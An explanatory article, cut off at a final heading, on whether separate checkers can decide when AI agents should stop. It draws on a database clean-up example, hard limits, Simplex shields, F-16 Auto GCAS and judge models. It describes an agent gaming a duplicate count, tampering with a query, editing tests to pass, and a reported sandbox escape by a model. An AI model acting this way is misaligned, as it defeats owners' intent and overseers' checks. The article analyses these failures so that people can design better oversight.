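# Can a separate check decide when an AI system should stop?

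## What a stop check is and what is disputed about it

A stop check, or "checker", is a program separate from an AI system that monitors the system and halts it when a stated condition is met. Engineers have long built similar devices for other machines. An overspeed governor, for example, trips a lift's brakes when the car descends too fast, without any information about why.

Interest in doing the same for AI has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that repeatedly choose an action and receive the result, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that one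 of its internal models had got out of its sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and into the internal systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A stop check includes a way to halt an AI system and a way to decide when to halt it. People disagree about whether anyone can build the second part. Some hold that developers can write down the stopping condition in advance, much as engineers set the trigger of a fire alarm. Others reply that nobody can do this for a trained system, because nobody wrote its behaviour.

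### One night's work and five rules

Suppose a company sets an agent to work overnight on its customer database. The agent is to merge duplicate entries, repair broken addresses and delete dead accounts. Before going home, the owner leaves five rules for when the work must stop:

- R1: after 8 hours.
- R2: after the agent has spent $200.
- R3: on any write outside the customer table.
- R4: when the clean-up is finished.
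- R5: when the agent is about to do damage the owner would not accept.

A new employee would understand all five without asking, but a program needs a signal, which is a quantity or event it can read. It also needs a stopping condition, which is the statement that should make it act when true, and a trigger level, which is the value of the signal at which it does act. The decision is the step that compares the signal with the trigger level, and the act of stopping is whatever actually ends the agent's work.

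R2 shows why the condition and the trigger level can differ. The signal is the reading on a billing meter, and the condition is that the agent has spent $200. Suppose the agent spends $4 a minute and the meter runs ten minutes behind. When the meter shows $200, the agent has actually spent $240. A checker that acts when the meter shows $160 would stop the agent at $200 of actual spending, provided the halt is immediate. The checker decides by comparing two numbers, and it might stop the agent by killing its process and canceling its payment card.

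However, the early trigger also causes false alarms, which are stops when nothing was wrong. On some nights the agent will reach $165 and then carry on with work that costs nothing. When the meter catches up and passes $160, the checker halts a job that was inside its budget. The $240 night is a miss, which is a late stop or no stop when something was wrong. Lowering the trigger level reduces misses but increases false alarms.

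Under R2, either error wastes a few dollars or some hours. Under R5, a missed stop does more harm than a needless one. If the checker halts the agent just before it deletes 3,000 accounts that really are dead, the owner loses the rest of the night's work, but if it lets the agent delete 3,000 accounts whose holders merely haven't bought anything since spring, the owner loses customers. A halt after the deletion also counts as a miss.

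R1 needs only a clock, and R3 needs a record of database writes, with a trigger level of one. Companies can already get something close to R1 by using credentials that expire after a set time, which Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended to IT Brew. Nothing directly measures "finished" or "unacceptable damage", so for R4 and R5 the checker has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them. Sherlock suggests sending an agent's calls through a gateway and watching for sudden jumps in their rate, large and unusual data pulls, or repeated refusals of permission. These are sensible things to watch, but a large data pull isn't itself damage and may well be the first step in cleaning up a big database.

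### What developers write and what training produces

People write every rule in a hand-coded program, so if the program stops at $200, a programmer can find the line that makes it stop and change the number. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted.

A model with a single weight shows how that works. Call the weight w, and let the model turn an input x into the output wx. The developer supplies one example: for the input 2, the output should be 6. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The training program then works out how the error changes as w changes. That slope is 2(wx − y)x, where y is the desired output, and here it comes to −16. The program moves w a small step against the slope:

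new w = old w − step size × slope = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output is now 3.6. A second round raises the weight to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. Over further rounds the weight approaches 3, though nobody entered that value.

In this toy case, somebody could have filled in the numbers by hand. No programmer could do that for a large language model, which has billions of weights or more and whose examples are stretches of text whose next word it must predict. The developers instead wrote the training program, including its measure of error and its step size, and chose the data. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* likens them for this reason to breeders, who shape the surroundings in which their animals develop. Developers have a good deal of influence over what goes into the process, but like breeders, they can still get a result they didn't want.

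Developers of an agent also write the loop that runs the model. The loop is ordinary hand-coded software that sends the model its instructions and some records from the database, receives a proposed action, carries it out and returns the result. It matters a great deal for stop checks because a programmer can add a line to it, or to a separate program between the loop and the database, that forbids writes outside the customer table. No one can add such a line to the model's weights, because they don't contain lines of code.

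Dean Roddey wrote in *AI: Threat or panacea?*, a thread on the programmers' forum CodeProject, that neural networks "aren't programmed, they are trained", and that they are much less deterministic than coded programs. The second claim is overstated. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and running the model is arithmetic, so the same input yields the same output, apart from randomness that developers add on purpose and small rounding differences. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in an untried case without running it.

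### Doing what it is told

The view that machines do what people tell them is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in The American Scholar). Much of the later argument depends on her words "know how".

A blunt modern version is the World of Weird Things blog post *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* (2011), which rejects the idea that AI builders will need to reward machines for cooperating. The post argues that trainers rely on a circuit in animals that links behaviour to consequences. Computers have no such circuit, in its view, so programmers set bounds on the computation instead. The post grants that an AI in charge of fuel supplies might pump far too much ethanol into a reservoir, but attributes this to a bug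 or to a faulty sensor reporting a shortage. It holds that fixing the sensor or overriding the command would solve the problem.

In *Link*, XiXi shared the post on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about advanced AI, and the blogger defended it there. He argued that anyone who doesn't want a machine to do something should put in a boundary. He gave a short Java method that he said would refuse to add two even numbers, and asked why the machine would ever decide to override the condition.

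One commenter answered that the two sides had different machines in mind. The blogger seemed to picture an ordinary computer carrying out instructions in a programming language. Others pictured something like an enormous neural network with little built in beyond some general guidance, whose training might indeed be a bit like training a pet. Another commenter wrote that "neural nets and genetic algorithms often don't do what they are told". (A genetic algorithm breeds candidate solutions by random variation and selection.) The blogger replied that they do exactly what they are told, and that strange behaviour comes from bugs. He had traced many bizarre faults to a bad loop or a missing symbol.

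In a third exchange, which came closer to the root of the dispute, a commenter gave the example of a bug that makes a program delete the contents of its programmer's hard drive. The program followed its instructions, but the programmer didn't want that result, and reading the source code afterwards won't bring the files back. The commenter argued that the more flexibly a program constructs its own strategies in unpredictable surroundings, the harder it is for its programmer to know what its instructions will make it do.

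So "told" can mean what someone instructed or what someone intended, and a machine can follow the instruction exactly while missing the intent. The blogger's own Java example shows this, even though he programs and the rule is one line about whether two integers are odd or even. His method adds two numbers if both are odd and otherwise returns −1. He meant to block only pairs of even numbers, such as 2 and 4, but the method also refuses pairs with one odd and one even number, such as 2 and 3. It therefore blocks three of the four combinations of odd and even instead of one, and if the four combinations are equally common, two in every three refusals are false alarms.

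The two sides were closer by the end. The blogger said he had never denied that any AI can get out of control, but objected to using rewards and punishments to manage it. His critic agreed that conditioning software by reward was a goofy idea. Training by reward is now an ordinary stage in building language models, so both their views on that point have dated badly. The critic still maintained a separate objection, that one cannot constrain an AI of human-level ability just by putting the right constraints in its code.

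Neither side in the 2011 thread proposed a program separate from the AI. Such a program changes the argument because a programmer can hand-code the checker, even though nobody hand-coded the agent. "It does what it is told" is much easier to believe about a short, readable piece of software, though the Java is a warning. A programmer may still be able to write a limit on the agent's behaviour even though nobody wrote the behaviour itself, just as a fence works on a dog whose behaviour nobody wrote. But someone has to be able to say where the limit should be, which the owner can do exactly for R3 but would struggle to do for R5.

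The forum post *stopping unaligned llms is easy* makes an even more optimistic claim, that a cheap second model could read a language model's text as it appears and shut that model down in time.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about stop checks often conflate three questions: whether anyone can write down the condition for stopping, whether a checker can detect when that condition holds, and whether the system then halts in time. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and the five rules differ on each question.

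A stopping condition can be harder to write than it looks. Mass Driver, in *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" is forum slang for an AI that improves itself explosively), proposed a "shield AI" that would keep other AIs from growing too powerful. It would stop once the risk had fallen to some low figure, such as 0.1% a year, or once it had gained its quota of any one of thousands of listed resources. A commenter whom Mass Driver addresses as Vladimir replied that "AI stops" is surprisingly difficult to express, because an AI exerts some influence on the world just by existing. Mass Driver suggested a test in which the AI would model the world with and without a given action, over spans from seconds to years, and check whether, for example, large amounts of water ended up in different places. In his next reply, Vladimir only pointed to a related argument about the hidden complexity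 of wishes, so he mostly asserted his objection in the thread without arguing for it.

It still has some force, mainly against a stop that the AI itself is supposed to want. A separate checker doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and an engineer can define the halt in plain terms: the process has ended and the passwords no longer work. The definition needs care, though, because if the agent has already started a long deletion job on the database server, killing the agent leaves the job running.

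Being able to stop an agent doesn't help anyone detect when to stop it. The security company CrowdStrike has launched an AI Kill Switch that, by the company's account, lets a security team terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of another security company, Mitiga. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," he said; the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, and in time. Parnes has a commercial interest in security, but his point holds regardless of who makes it. In the terms used here, CrowdStrike is selling the act of stopping, and the customer still has to find the signal, the condition and the trigger level. That takes a minute for R1, but for R5 the checker would have to recognise damage before it happens, by the standards of an owner who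 is asleep. Computability theory also limits what any program can establish in advance about programs in general.

A rule that passes on the other two counts can still fail because of timing. R3 is easy to write, and any write outside the customer table will appear in the database's own log. But the log records a write only after it has happened, so a checker that reads it can prevent a second stray write but not the first. To enforce R3 as the owner worded it, or to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent, the checker has to hold each write until it has checked the destination. Waiting for a person adds further delay. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may press the button when AI sits inside business software. In the overnight example both are asleep, so a checker that only sends an alert won't get an answer until morning.

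## Stopping conditions that can be written exactly

The owner's first three rules depend on time, money and a database table, all of which are outside the agent, so a programmer can put them into the loop that runs the model without looking at the model's weights. The version below also limits the number of steps.

```
deadline = now() + 8 hours
spent    = 0

repeat at most 5,000 times:
    if now() >= deadline:         halt("R1: time")
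    if spent + MAX_COST > 200:    halt("R2: money")

    action = ask_model(history)
    if action writes outside the customer table:
                                  halt("R3: permission")

    result  = carry_out(action)
    spent   = spent + cost of this round
    history = history + action + result

halt("step limit")
```

MAX_COST is the most that one round can cost, say 50 cents, counting both the call to the model and the action. Before each round, the program checks that the spending so far plus MAX_COST is no more than $200. If the check passes, the round can't take the total over $200. This doesn't depend on the model, and the limit would hold even for a program that picked its actions at random.

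With counting ahead, the checker also no longer needs the slow billing meter, which forced it to act at $160. The drawback is that the loop may halt with up to 50 cents unspent. The method also requires that no step can cost more than 50 cents. Developers can cap the length of a model's output and therefore its price, but an outside service that bills afterwards may have no maximum price.

The other two rules also need care. The loop checks the clock only between actions, so a long deletion job may run past the deadline unless it has its own timer. For R3, the database may be set up so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders in another table. A test that checks only the table name in the command would allow the command to run.

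Without such limits, a loop ends only when the model reports that the work is done. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, the technology blogger Hemingway (2026) built such an agent and fixed its answer at "not yet", so it called a pretend paid tool five times a second for as long as he let it run. A cap of 50 steps stopped it. He also repeats a secondhand story of four agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth. Every health check was normal, and the owners noticed only when a $47,000 bill arrived. The story is hard to verify, but if the cost built up evenly, it came to about $178 an hour, and a $200 limit would have ended the job in a little over an hour.

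Hemingway's code adds an off switch, a flag stored outside the agent that the loop reads before each action. If the flag is missing, the code lets the agent continue, although his post recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning that a fault stops the agent. So even someone who writes an exact condition still has to decide what happens when the signal is missing. For the database job, stopping needlessly is less harmful than failing to stop.

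### The stop that a language model learns

Language models acquire their own stopping signal in training. A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. Because training texts finish with this token, the model learns to predict it where a text would normally end. The output ends when the surrounding software selects the token.

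Nobody writes the condition for this stop, and it can fail in a way that is easy to calculate. Let e_t be the probability that the model gives to the end token at step t, if the text hasn't ended already. To keep things simple, suppose that it depends only on t and not on what the text says. Then

P(still running after T steps) = (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_T)

and the probability of never ending is the value this product approaches as T grows. If e_t is 1% at every step, the product falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps and goes on falling towards zero. But suppose that e_t shrinks as the text gets longer, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on. The product is then (T + 2) / (2(T + 1)), which approaches one half. Half of all texts would never end, even though each of them could have ended at any step. In general, a model can run forever with positive probability if the e_t shrink so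 fast that their sum is finite.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that many common designs avoid this problem. These networks compute each token's probability from an internal state, a list of numbers written h_t:

p(token v) = exp(u_v · h_t + c_v) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

where u_v and c_v are weights belonging to the token. Many designs keep the state within fixed bounds, by rescaling it or passing it through a function with a limited range. The exponents then stay within bounds too, so the end token's probability can't drop below some fixed positive number ξ. The chance of still running after T steps is at most (1 − ξ)^T, which goes to zero.

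That settles the matter only if the software draws each token according to the model's full set of probabilities, and it often doesn't. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial texts and extends those. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. All of these methods discard unlikely tokens at each step. If the end token is always among those discarded, the software will never select it, no matter how many steps it runs.

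Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen by constructing a small network that always ranks the end token last. Every text ends when tokens are sampled from the network's full probabilities, but no text ends if the decoding method drops even the lowest-ranked token. The proof shows only that such networks exist, so they also measured how often ordinary trained networks fail to stop. They gave two kinds of small recurrent network the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With greedy decoding, about 12% of the simpler network's continuations reached that limit, as did 1.5% of the other's. With nucleus sampling at a low threshold, the rates were about 0.1% or less. With sampling from the full probabilities, every continuation ended before the limit. They then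 fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that 38% of its greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens.

These rates are not a reliable guide to current models, which are far larger and go through more kinds of training. The cause is still worth knowing because it lies in the combination of model and decoding software, and examining the model alone would not reveal it.

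Welleck and colleagues offer two remedies. One keeps the end token on the shortlist at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling, which restores the guarantee for any network with a bounded state. The other changes the network so that the end token's probability can only rise. By step t it is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1), where ε is a small number that the developer chooses. With ε at 0.001, this floor passes one half after roughly 690 tokens. No other token can then be more probable, so greedy decoding has to select the end token. In effect, this is a soft length limit built into the network. With ε at 0.0001, the floor takes about 6,900 tokens to reach one half, and in the experiment a few texts still overran the 1,500-token limit. For GPT-2, the change cut overruns from 38% to zero, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

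A length cap can stop the text without any change to the model. The software counts tokens and stops at a set number, such as 500, whatever the model's weights or decoding method. The researchers also needed caps, because they could not wait for a text that never ends. A cap guarantees that the text stops, but it may cut the text off before it is finished, even in the middle of a sentence.

In an agent, the end token stops one reply but not the loop, so a model that ends every reply properly can still keep the agent running for hours.

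### When halting isn't enough

After the loop halts the clean-up agent, the database stays as it is. A car at speed or an aircraft in a dive can't safely do nothing, so a stop check for machines like these needs something to hand control to.

Control engineers have a standard design for this called the Simplex arrangement, one of a family of methods known as run-time assurance. It has an untrusted controller, which does the job well but which nobody can verify, and a simple trusted controller, which does little more than keep the machine safe. A checker switches between them based on a set of recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

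In every cycle, the checker computes which states the machine could reach by the next cycle if the untrusted controller stayed in charge. If all of those states are recoverable, the untrusted controller keeps control. If any of them isn't, the checker switches to the trusted controller at once, while the machine is still in a recoverable state. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one.

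This is the same proof as for the $200 limit, with recoverable states in place of money. It depends on how the machine moves and what the trusted controller can do. It assumes nothing about the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network or a person. The engineer has to identify the recoverable states, and the two cases below show how.

### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Such an agent is at its most dangerous early on, when it knows least and tries everything. Their "shield" is a program that blocks unsafe actions both during training and afterwards, and a computer builds it before training starts. The method has four steps:

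1. Write the safety requirement as an automaton, a chart of states and arrows in which every violation leads to an error state.
2. Write a second automaton for the surroundings, showing what could happen after each action. It can be coarse, but it mustn't leave out anything that can really occur.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each turn the surroundings produce any event that the second automaton allows, and the agent's side then picks an action.
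4. Start with all the states that are free of error. Remove each state in which some event would leave the agent's side with no action leading to a remaining state. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

The remaining states form the "winning region". At runtime, the shield allows an action only if it leads to another state in that region.

The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While its valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent's task is to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

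The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nobody is drawing water, so from 94 litres the level could reach 100. When the level is low, closing the valve could let it fall by 3 litres before the valve can open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level is 4 litres. These limits follow from the flow rates and the three-second rule, so nobody had to choose them. The computer found them in under a second by solving a game with 602 states.

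Opening the valve at 94 litres would usually do no harm, because someone would be running a tap. The shield would block it anyway, so it produces false alarms. But Alshiekh and colleagues proved that it never blocks more than it must. It forbids an action only when, according to its description of the surroundings, nothing the agent did afterwards could rule out a violation. The only way to have fewer false alarms is to describe the surroundings more precisely.

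A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works even on an agent whose weights no longer change. However, an agent that trains with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them. The guarantee applies to the agent and shield together, so Alshiekh and colleagues say that the shield has to stay on after training.

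They tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, an agent learned to drive a car around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing into walls at the end of the run, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In two small grid worlds, only the unshielded robots were penalized. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the score. In the tank, all the agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

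These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. In the grid worlds, the shield had an exact description of the surroundings. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the picture on the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that this need is unavoidable. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102.

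The test for R3 in the loop above is about the simplest shield possible. It needs no planning ahead, because refusing a write leaves the database as it was.

### The F-16's last moment to pull up

The best-documented system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such accidents with its F-16s between 1992 and 2004, and that 24 people died. Cockpit warnings hadn't solved the problem, since an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. Auto GCAS takes control of the aircraft, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

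In the Simplex arrangement, the pilot is the untrusted controller. Nobody programmed the pilot's behaviour, and the system has no sensor to detect whether he is unconscious or flying low on purpose. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide by the VAIL Project of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides such systems into a monitor that predicts collisions and a separate controller that flies the escape manoeuvre.

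The F-16 system has three design requirements. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation, lists them in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last partly because an automatic pull-up at the wrong moment could itself kill someone. The system therefore acts only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. The FAA VAIL Project explains, for example, that it switches itself off if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is. When Auto GCAS does nothing, a usually competent pilot goes on flying. The database agent needs the opposite rule, so a missing signal should halt its work. The second requirement ranks above the third because pilots can turn the system off, and would if it kept interrupting them.

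To find the last moment to act, the system repeats a calculation throughout the flight. It reads the aircraft's position and motion, scans a stored digital map of the terrain ahead, groups the points by distance and keeps the highest one in each group. This gives a side-view profile of the ground. The system then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. According to the U.S. Air Force, the autopilot starts the recovery as soon as the predicted path touches the profile.

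A rough calculation shows why a fixed minimum height wouldn't do. For an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ, with a delay of d seconds before the pull begins, the height lost in recovering over flat ground is about

v × sin γ × d + v² × (1 − cos γ) / 4g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and 4g appears because one of the five g only holds the aircraft up. At 250 metres a second with a one-second delay, the aircraft loses about 640 metres of altitude in a 45-degree dive and about 70 in a 10-degree dive. A checker that always acted at 640 metres would interrupt the shallow dive about 13 seconds too early, while one that always acted at 70 metres would act too late to pull out of the steep dive. The real system uses a detailed model of the aircraft, including its mass, load and available thrust.

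For this reason Skoog measures safety in time rather than distance. The "available reaction time" is how much later the recovery could start without the aircraft hitting the ground. In flight tests, crews began with runs that left at least four seconds, then lowered that minimum to three, two and finally one and a half.

The designers also had to find out how early a recovery could start without annoying the pilot. In tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and then rated how anxious they had been. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this gave the designers a "nuisance budget", which runs from the moment when a pilot would no longer find the recovery a nuisance to the last moment when the hardest possible pull could still clear the ground. Fifteen test pilots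 whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed gave the lack of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A "save" is always partly a judgement, because nobody can know that the pilot wouldn't have recovered. The same source estimates that flights into terrain cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

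False alarms vary much more from one version to another. A pilot quoted by the military aviation site Fighter Sweep counted three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of F-16 flying in his unit, though this is not an official figure. For light aircraft, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested software from a NASA project. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5% of collisions. The study then ran the software on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights and found that it would have taken control needlessly in over 30% of them. That is very roughly one such flight for every hour and a quarter in the air, compared with one nuisance pull-up in over 300 hours on the F-16.

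Many of the needless activations came near airports, which probably explains much of the gap. Pilots fly towards the ground on purpose when they land, and light aircraft spend much of their short flights doing so. The stopping condition was exact, and the software evidently computed it well, but a predicted collision near a runway is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Such problems may be fixable. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the FAA, describes a system built on the same NASA project. In flight tests, the system caused few needless activations, including around airports, but the tests covered only 53 flights and about 61 hours.

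### What exact limits leave out

Engineers could build the tank's shield and the F-16's system because they could measure the hazard, had a good model of how things move, and knew a recovery that works. The guarantee is weaker if any one of these is missing.

Automatic emergency braking in cars shows what happens when the measurement is weak. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an aim much like that of the Simplex arrangement: from any state in a known safe set, braking must keep the car within that set. The physics of braking is well understood, and a stationary car is usually safe. But the car must first detect a cyclist ahead, often with a learned system that may miss her. The checker can then apply its rule correctly to wrong information about the road. Rueß and Burton add that nobody can list in advance all the situations that could arise in open surroundings such as city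 traffic.

For R5, the rule against unacceptable damage, the owner can't measure the hazard directly, has hardly any model of what leads to it and often has no way to recover. This difficulty is common with learned systems. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers turn to machine learning for tasks they can't program directly. When nobody can specify a task well enough to program it, its failures are often hard to specify too.

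The clean-up agent could therefore obey R1, R2 and R3 and still do great harm. A single command that deletes 3,000 active customers writes only to the customer table, and it might take less than a second and cost less than a cent, in which case it would pass every check in the loop.

The owner can narrow this gap with more exact rules. A limit of 100 deletions a night would keep the loss to 100 customers, whatever the model does, but it would also halt the job on a night when 3,000 accounts really are dead. It might be better to change the database so that "deleting" an account only hides it for 30 days. The owner could then restore accounts deleted by mistake and set a much looser limit. Neither measure helps if the agent copies the customer table to an outside address, because R3 forbids only writes to the database and nobody can undo the copy once it has been sent.

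## Stopping conditions that need judgement

Rules R4 and R5 would be as easy to enforce as the others if the agent kept variables called "finished" and "about to do damage". Hand-coded programs often have such variables. A backup tool, for example, can set "finished" to true after it copies the last file, and a checker can read that variable.

A language model has no such variables. It has weights and it has activations, which are the numbers it computes from the weights while processing a text, and nobody assigned a meaning to either. The activations may well differ between a model that has more to do and one that is wrapping up, but someone would have to find the difference by comparing many examples. Even then, the checker would be reading only the model's estimate of whether the clean-up is finished. Whether it is finished depends on the database and on what the owner wants, and the model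 can be wrong about both.

Designers therefore use substitutes. One is a proxy, such as the number of duplicates left. Another is a second model that reads about the agent's work and gives a verdict. A third is a classifier, a program that learns from human-labelled examples to sort cases into categories (here "stop" and "carry on").

Designers must also choose what the checker reads. Actions are the strongest evidence, but an action may cause harm before the checker has judged it. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, which gives the checker something to read earlier, but the model may not act on that reasoning. Activations are available even earlier, but using them requires a trained classifier, which may learn to detect something that only correlated with the right answer in its training examples.

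### Four wrong ways to remove duplicates

Suppose the customer table has 60,000 records, including 4,000 pairs of records for the same customer. The owner turns R4 into a query that counts pairs with the same name and address, then tells the agent to work until the count is zero.

The owner expects the agent to merge each pair, which means comparing the two records, keeping the newer details and moving the old orders across. But the agent could also bring the count to zero by:

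- deleting the older record in each pair, along with any phone number that only that record contained;
- deleting both records, which removes 4,000 customers;
- adding a full stop to one of the two names, so that they no longer match;
- emptying the table.

All four satisfy the condition, and R3 permits them because each writes only to the customer table. Each also takes only a command or two, while merging takes 4,000 comparisons. The limits on time and money make this problem slightly worse, because an agent that has to finish within eight hours and $200 has more reason to take a short cut.

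AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a stated requirement in a way that defeats its purpose, with or without malice. The number of duplicates was a good measure of the table's tidiness while clerks merged records in the usual way, but a system that searches for any way to reach zero may find one that makes the table worse. Because the checker tests only the count, it would record the job as finished if the agent emptied the table, though a capable language model would probably infer that the owner doesn't want that.

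The owner can add conditions. Requiring the table to end with exactly 56,000 records rules out three of the four shortcuts, and requiring every old phone number and order to survive rules out the fourth. An agent that attached orders to the wrong customers would still pass. The added conditions cover only what the owner has thought of, but they are worth including because the failures that remain are rarer or milder.

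The proxy can also fail in the opposite direction. A father and son with the same name and address are two customers, but the query counts them as a duplicate. If the table contains such a pair, a careful agent will never finish, because it would have to alter or delete a correct record to bring the count to zero.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), suggested a way to limit the damage from such mistakes. The AI would halt and wait for instructions as soon as it was 99.95% sure of having improved its objective by 1%, so that the programmers could see which way it was heading. The owner could do much the same by having the agent process 40 pairs and checking the results before she goes home. This catches a bad method early, provided the agent uses the same method on the other 3,960 pairs.

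### When the reading is false

In all four shortcuts, the count was correct, because the query would have found no matching pairs. In measurement tampering, a system makes sensors show success without changing what they are supposed to measure.

Suppose the query that counts duplicates runs slowly, and the agent is allowed to fix slow queries. It adds a filter that skips every record more than a year old. The query becomes fast and the count falls to zero, but most of the duplicates are still there. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, but a checker that reads only the count cannot distinguish this result from one where the duplicates were actually removed.

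The owner can put the sensor out of the agent's reach. The checker can run its own copy of the query from a machine the agent can't write to. It can also test the query on a small table with 20 known duplicates and halt the agent if the query finds any other number. But the agent has to write to the customer table, so it can still change what an unaltered query finds there. The added full stop does this, and it could be called either gaming or tampering.

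A person with a stop button is also a kind of sensor. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, imagines a machine that makes a wished-for outcome happen. It has an emergency button for users who regret their wish. Its makers assume they can keep users happy by setting the machine to avoid any future in which someone presses the button. When a user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The machine has met the requirement because nobody pressed the button. This thought experiment proves nothing about real systems, but it describes the real design error of rewarding a system for the absence of complaints when it can also prevent people from complaining.

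### A second model as judge

A judge model can take in far more than a count. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses one to decide when a job is complete. As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, the user types the command /goal and a condition, for example that all the tests in a folder pass. After each turn of work, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, by default a small, fast one. The second model returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

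- *Not yet met.* The agent starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- *Met.* The software clears the goal and the agent may stop.
- *Impossible.* The software clears the goal and records a failure.

The third verdict is useful for cases like the father and son. Without it, an honest agent could keep getting "not yet" forever. The software also stops the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, which catches an agent that only argues with the judge.

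This judge sees only what the agent has brought into the conversation, and can't run commands or open files itself. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A good condition has a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it and limits on what the agent may change, such as "no other test file is modified". These limits matter because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test.

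For the clean-up job, the owner might ask the agent to run the duplicate query and show that it returns zero. If the agent had added the filter, the judge would see a real command that did return zero. It might notice the filter if the edit appeared earlier in the conversation, which a simple count could not do. But the agent chooses which commands to run, so it largely determines what evidence the judge sees. The same is true of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Its judge accepts a job as done only on concrete evidence, such as a command result or a file excerpt. That rule stops the agent from finishing on a bare claim of success, but it doesn't ensure that the agent provides the right evidence.

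Users can also give the judge a condition that doesn't need judgement. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to limit how long a goal runs. The agent then reports its progress against that number, and the judge reads the report. The step limit in the owner's loop doesn't rely on the agent or the judge. Claude Code also lets users set limits of that kind with their own script, which runs at the end of every turn.

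A completion judge would be a poor safeguard against damage, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. It runs between turns, so a deletion made during a turn has already happened by the time the judge checks. If a background command is still running when a turn ends, the software skips the check. This is sensible for R4, because nobody can assess half-finished work, but for R5 that work may be what needs stopping.

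### Whether a clever system would correct itself

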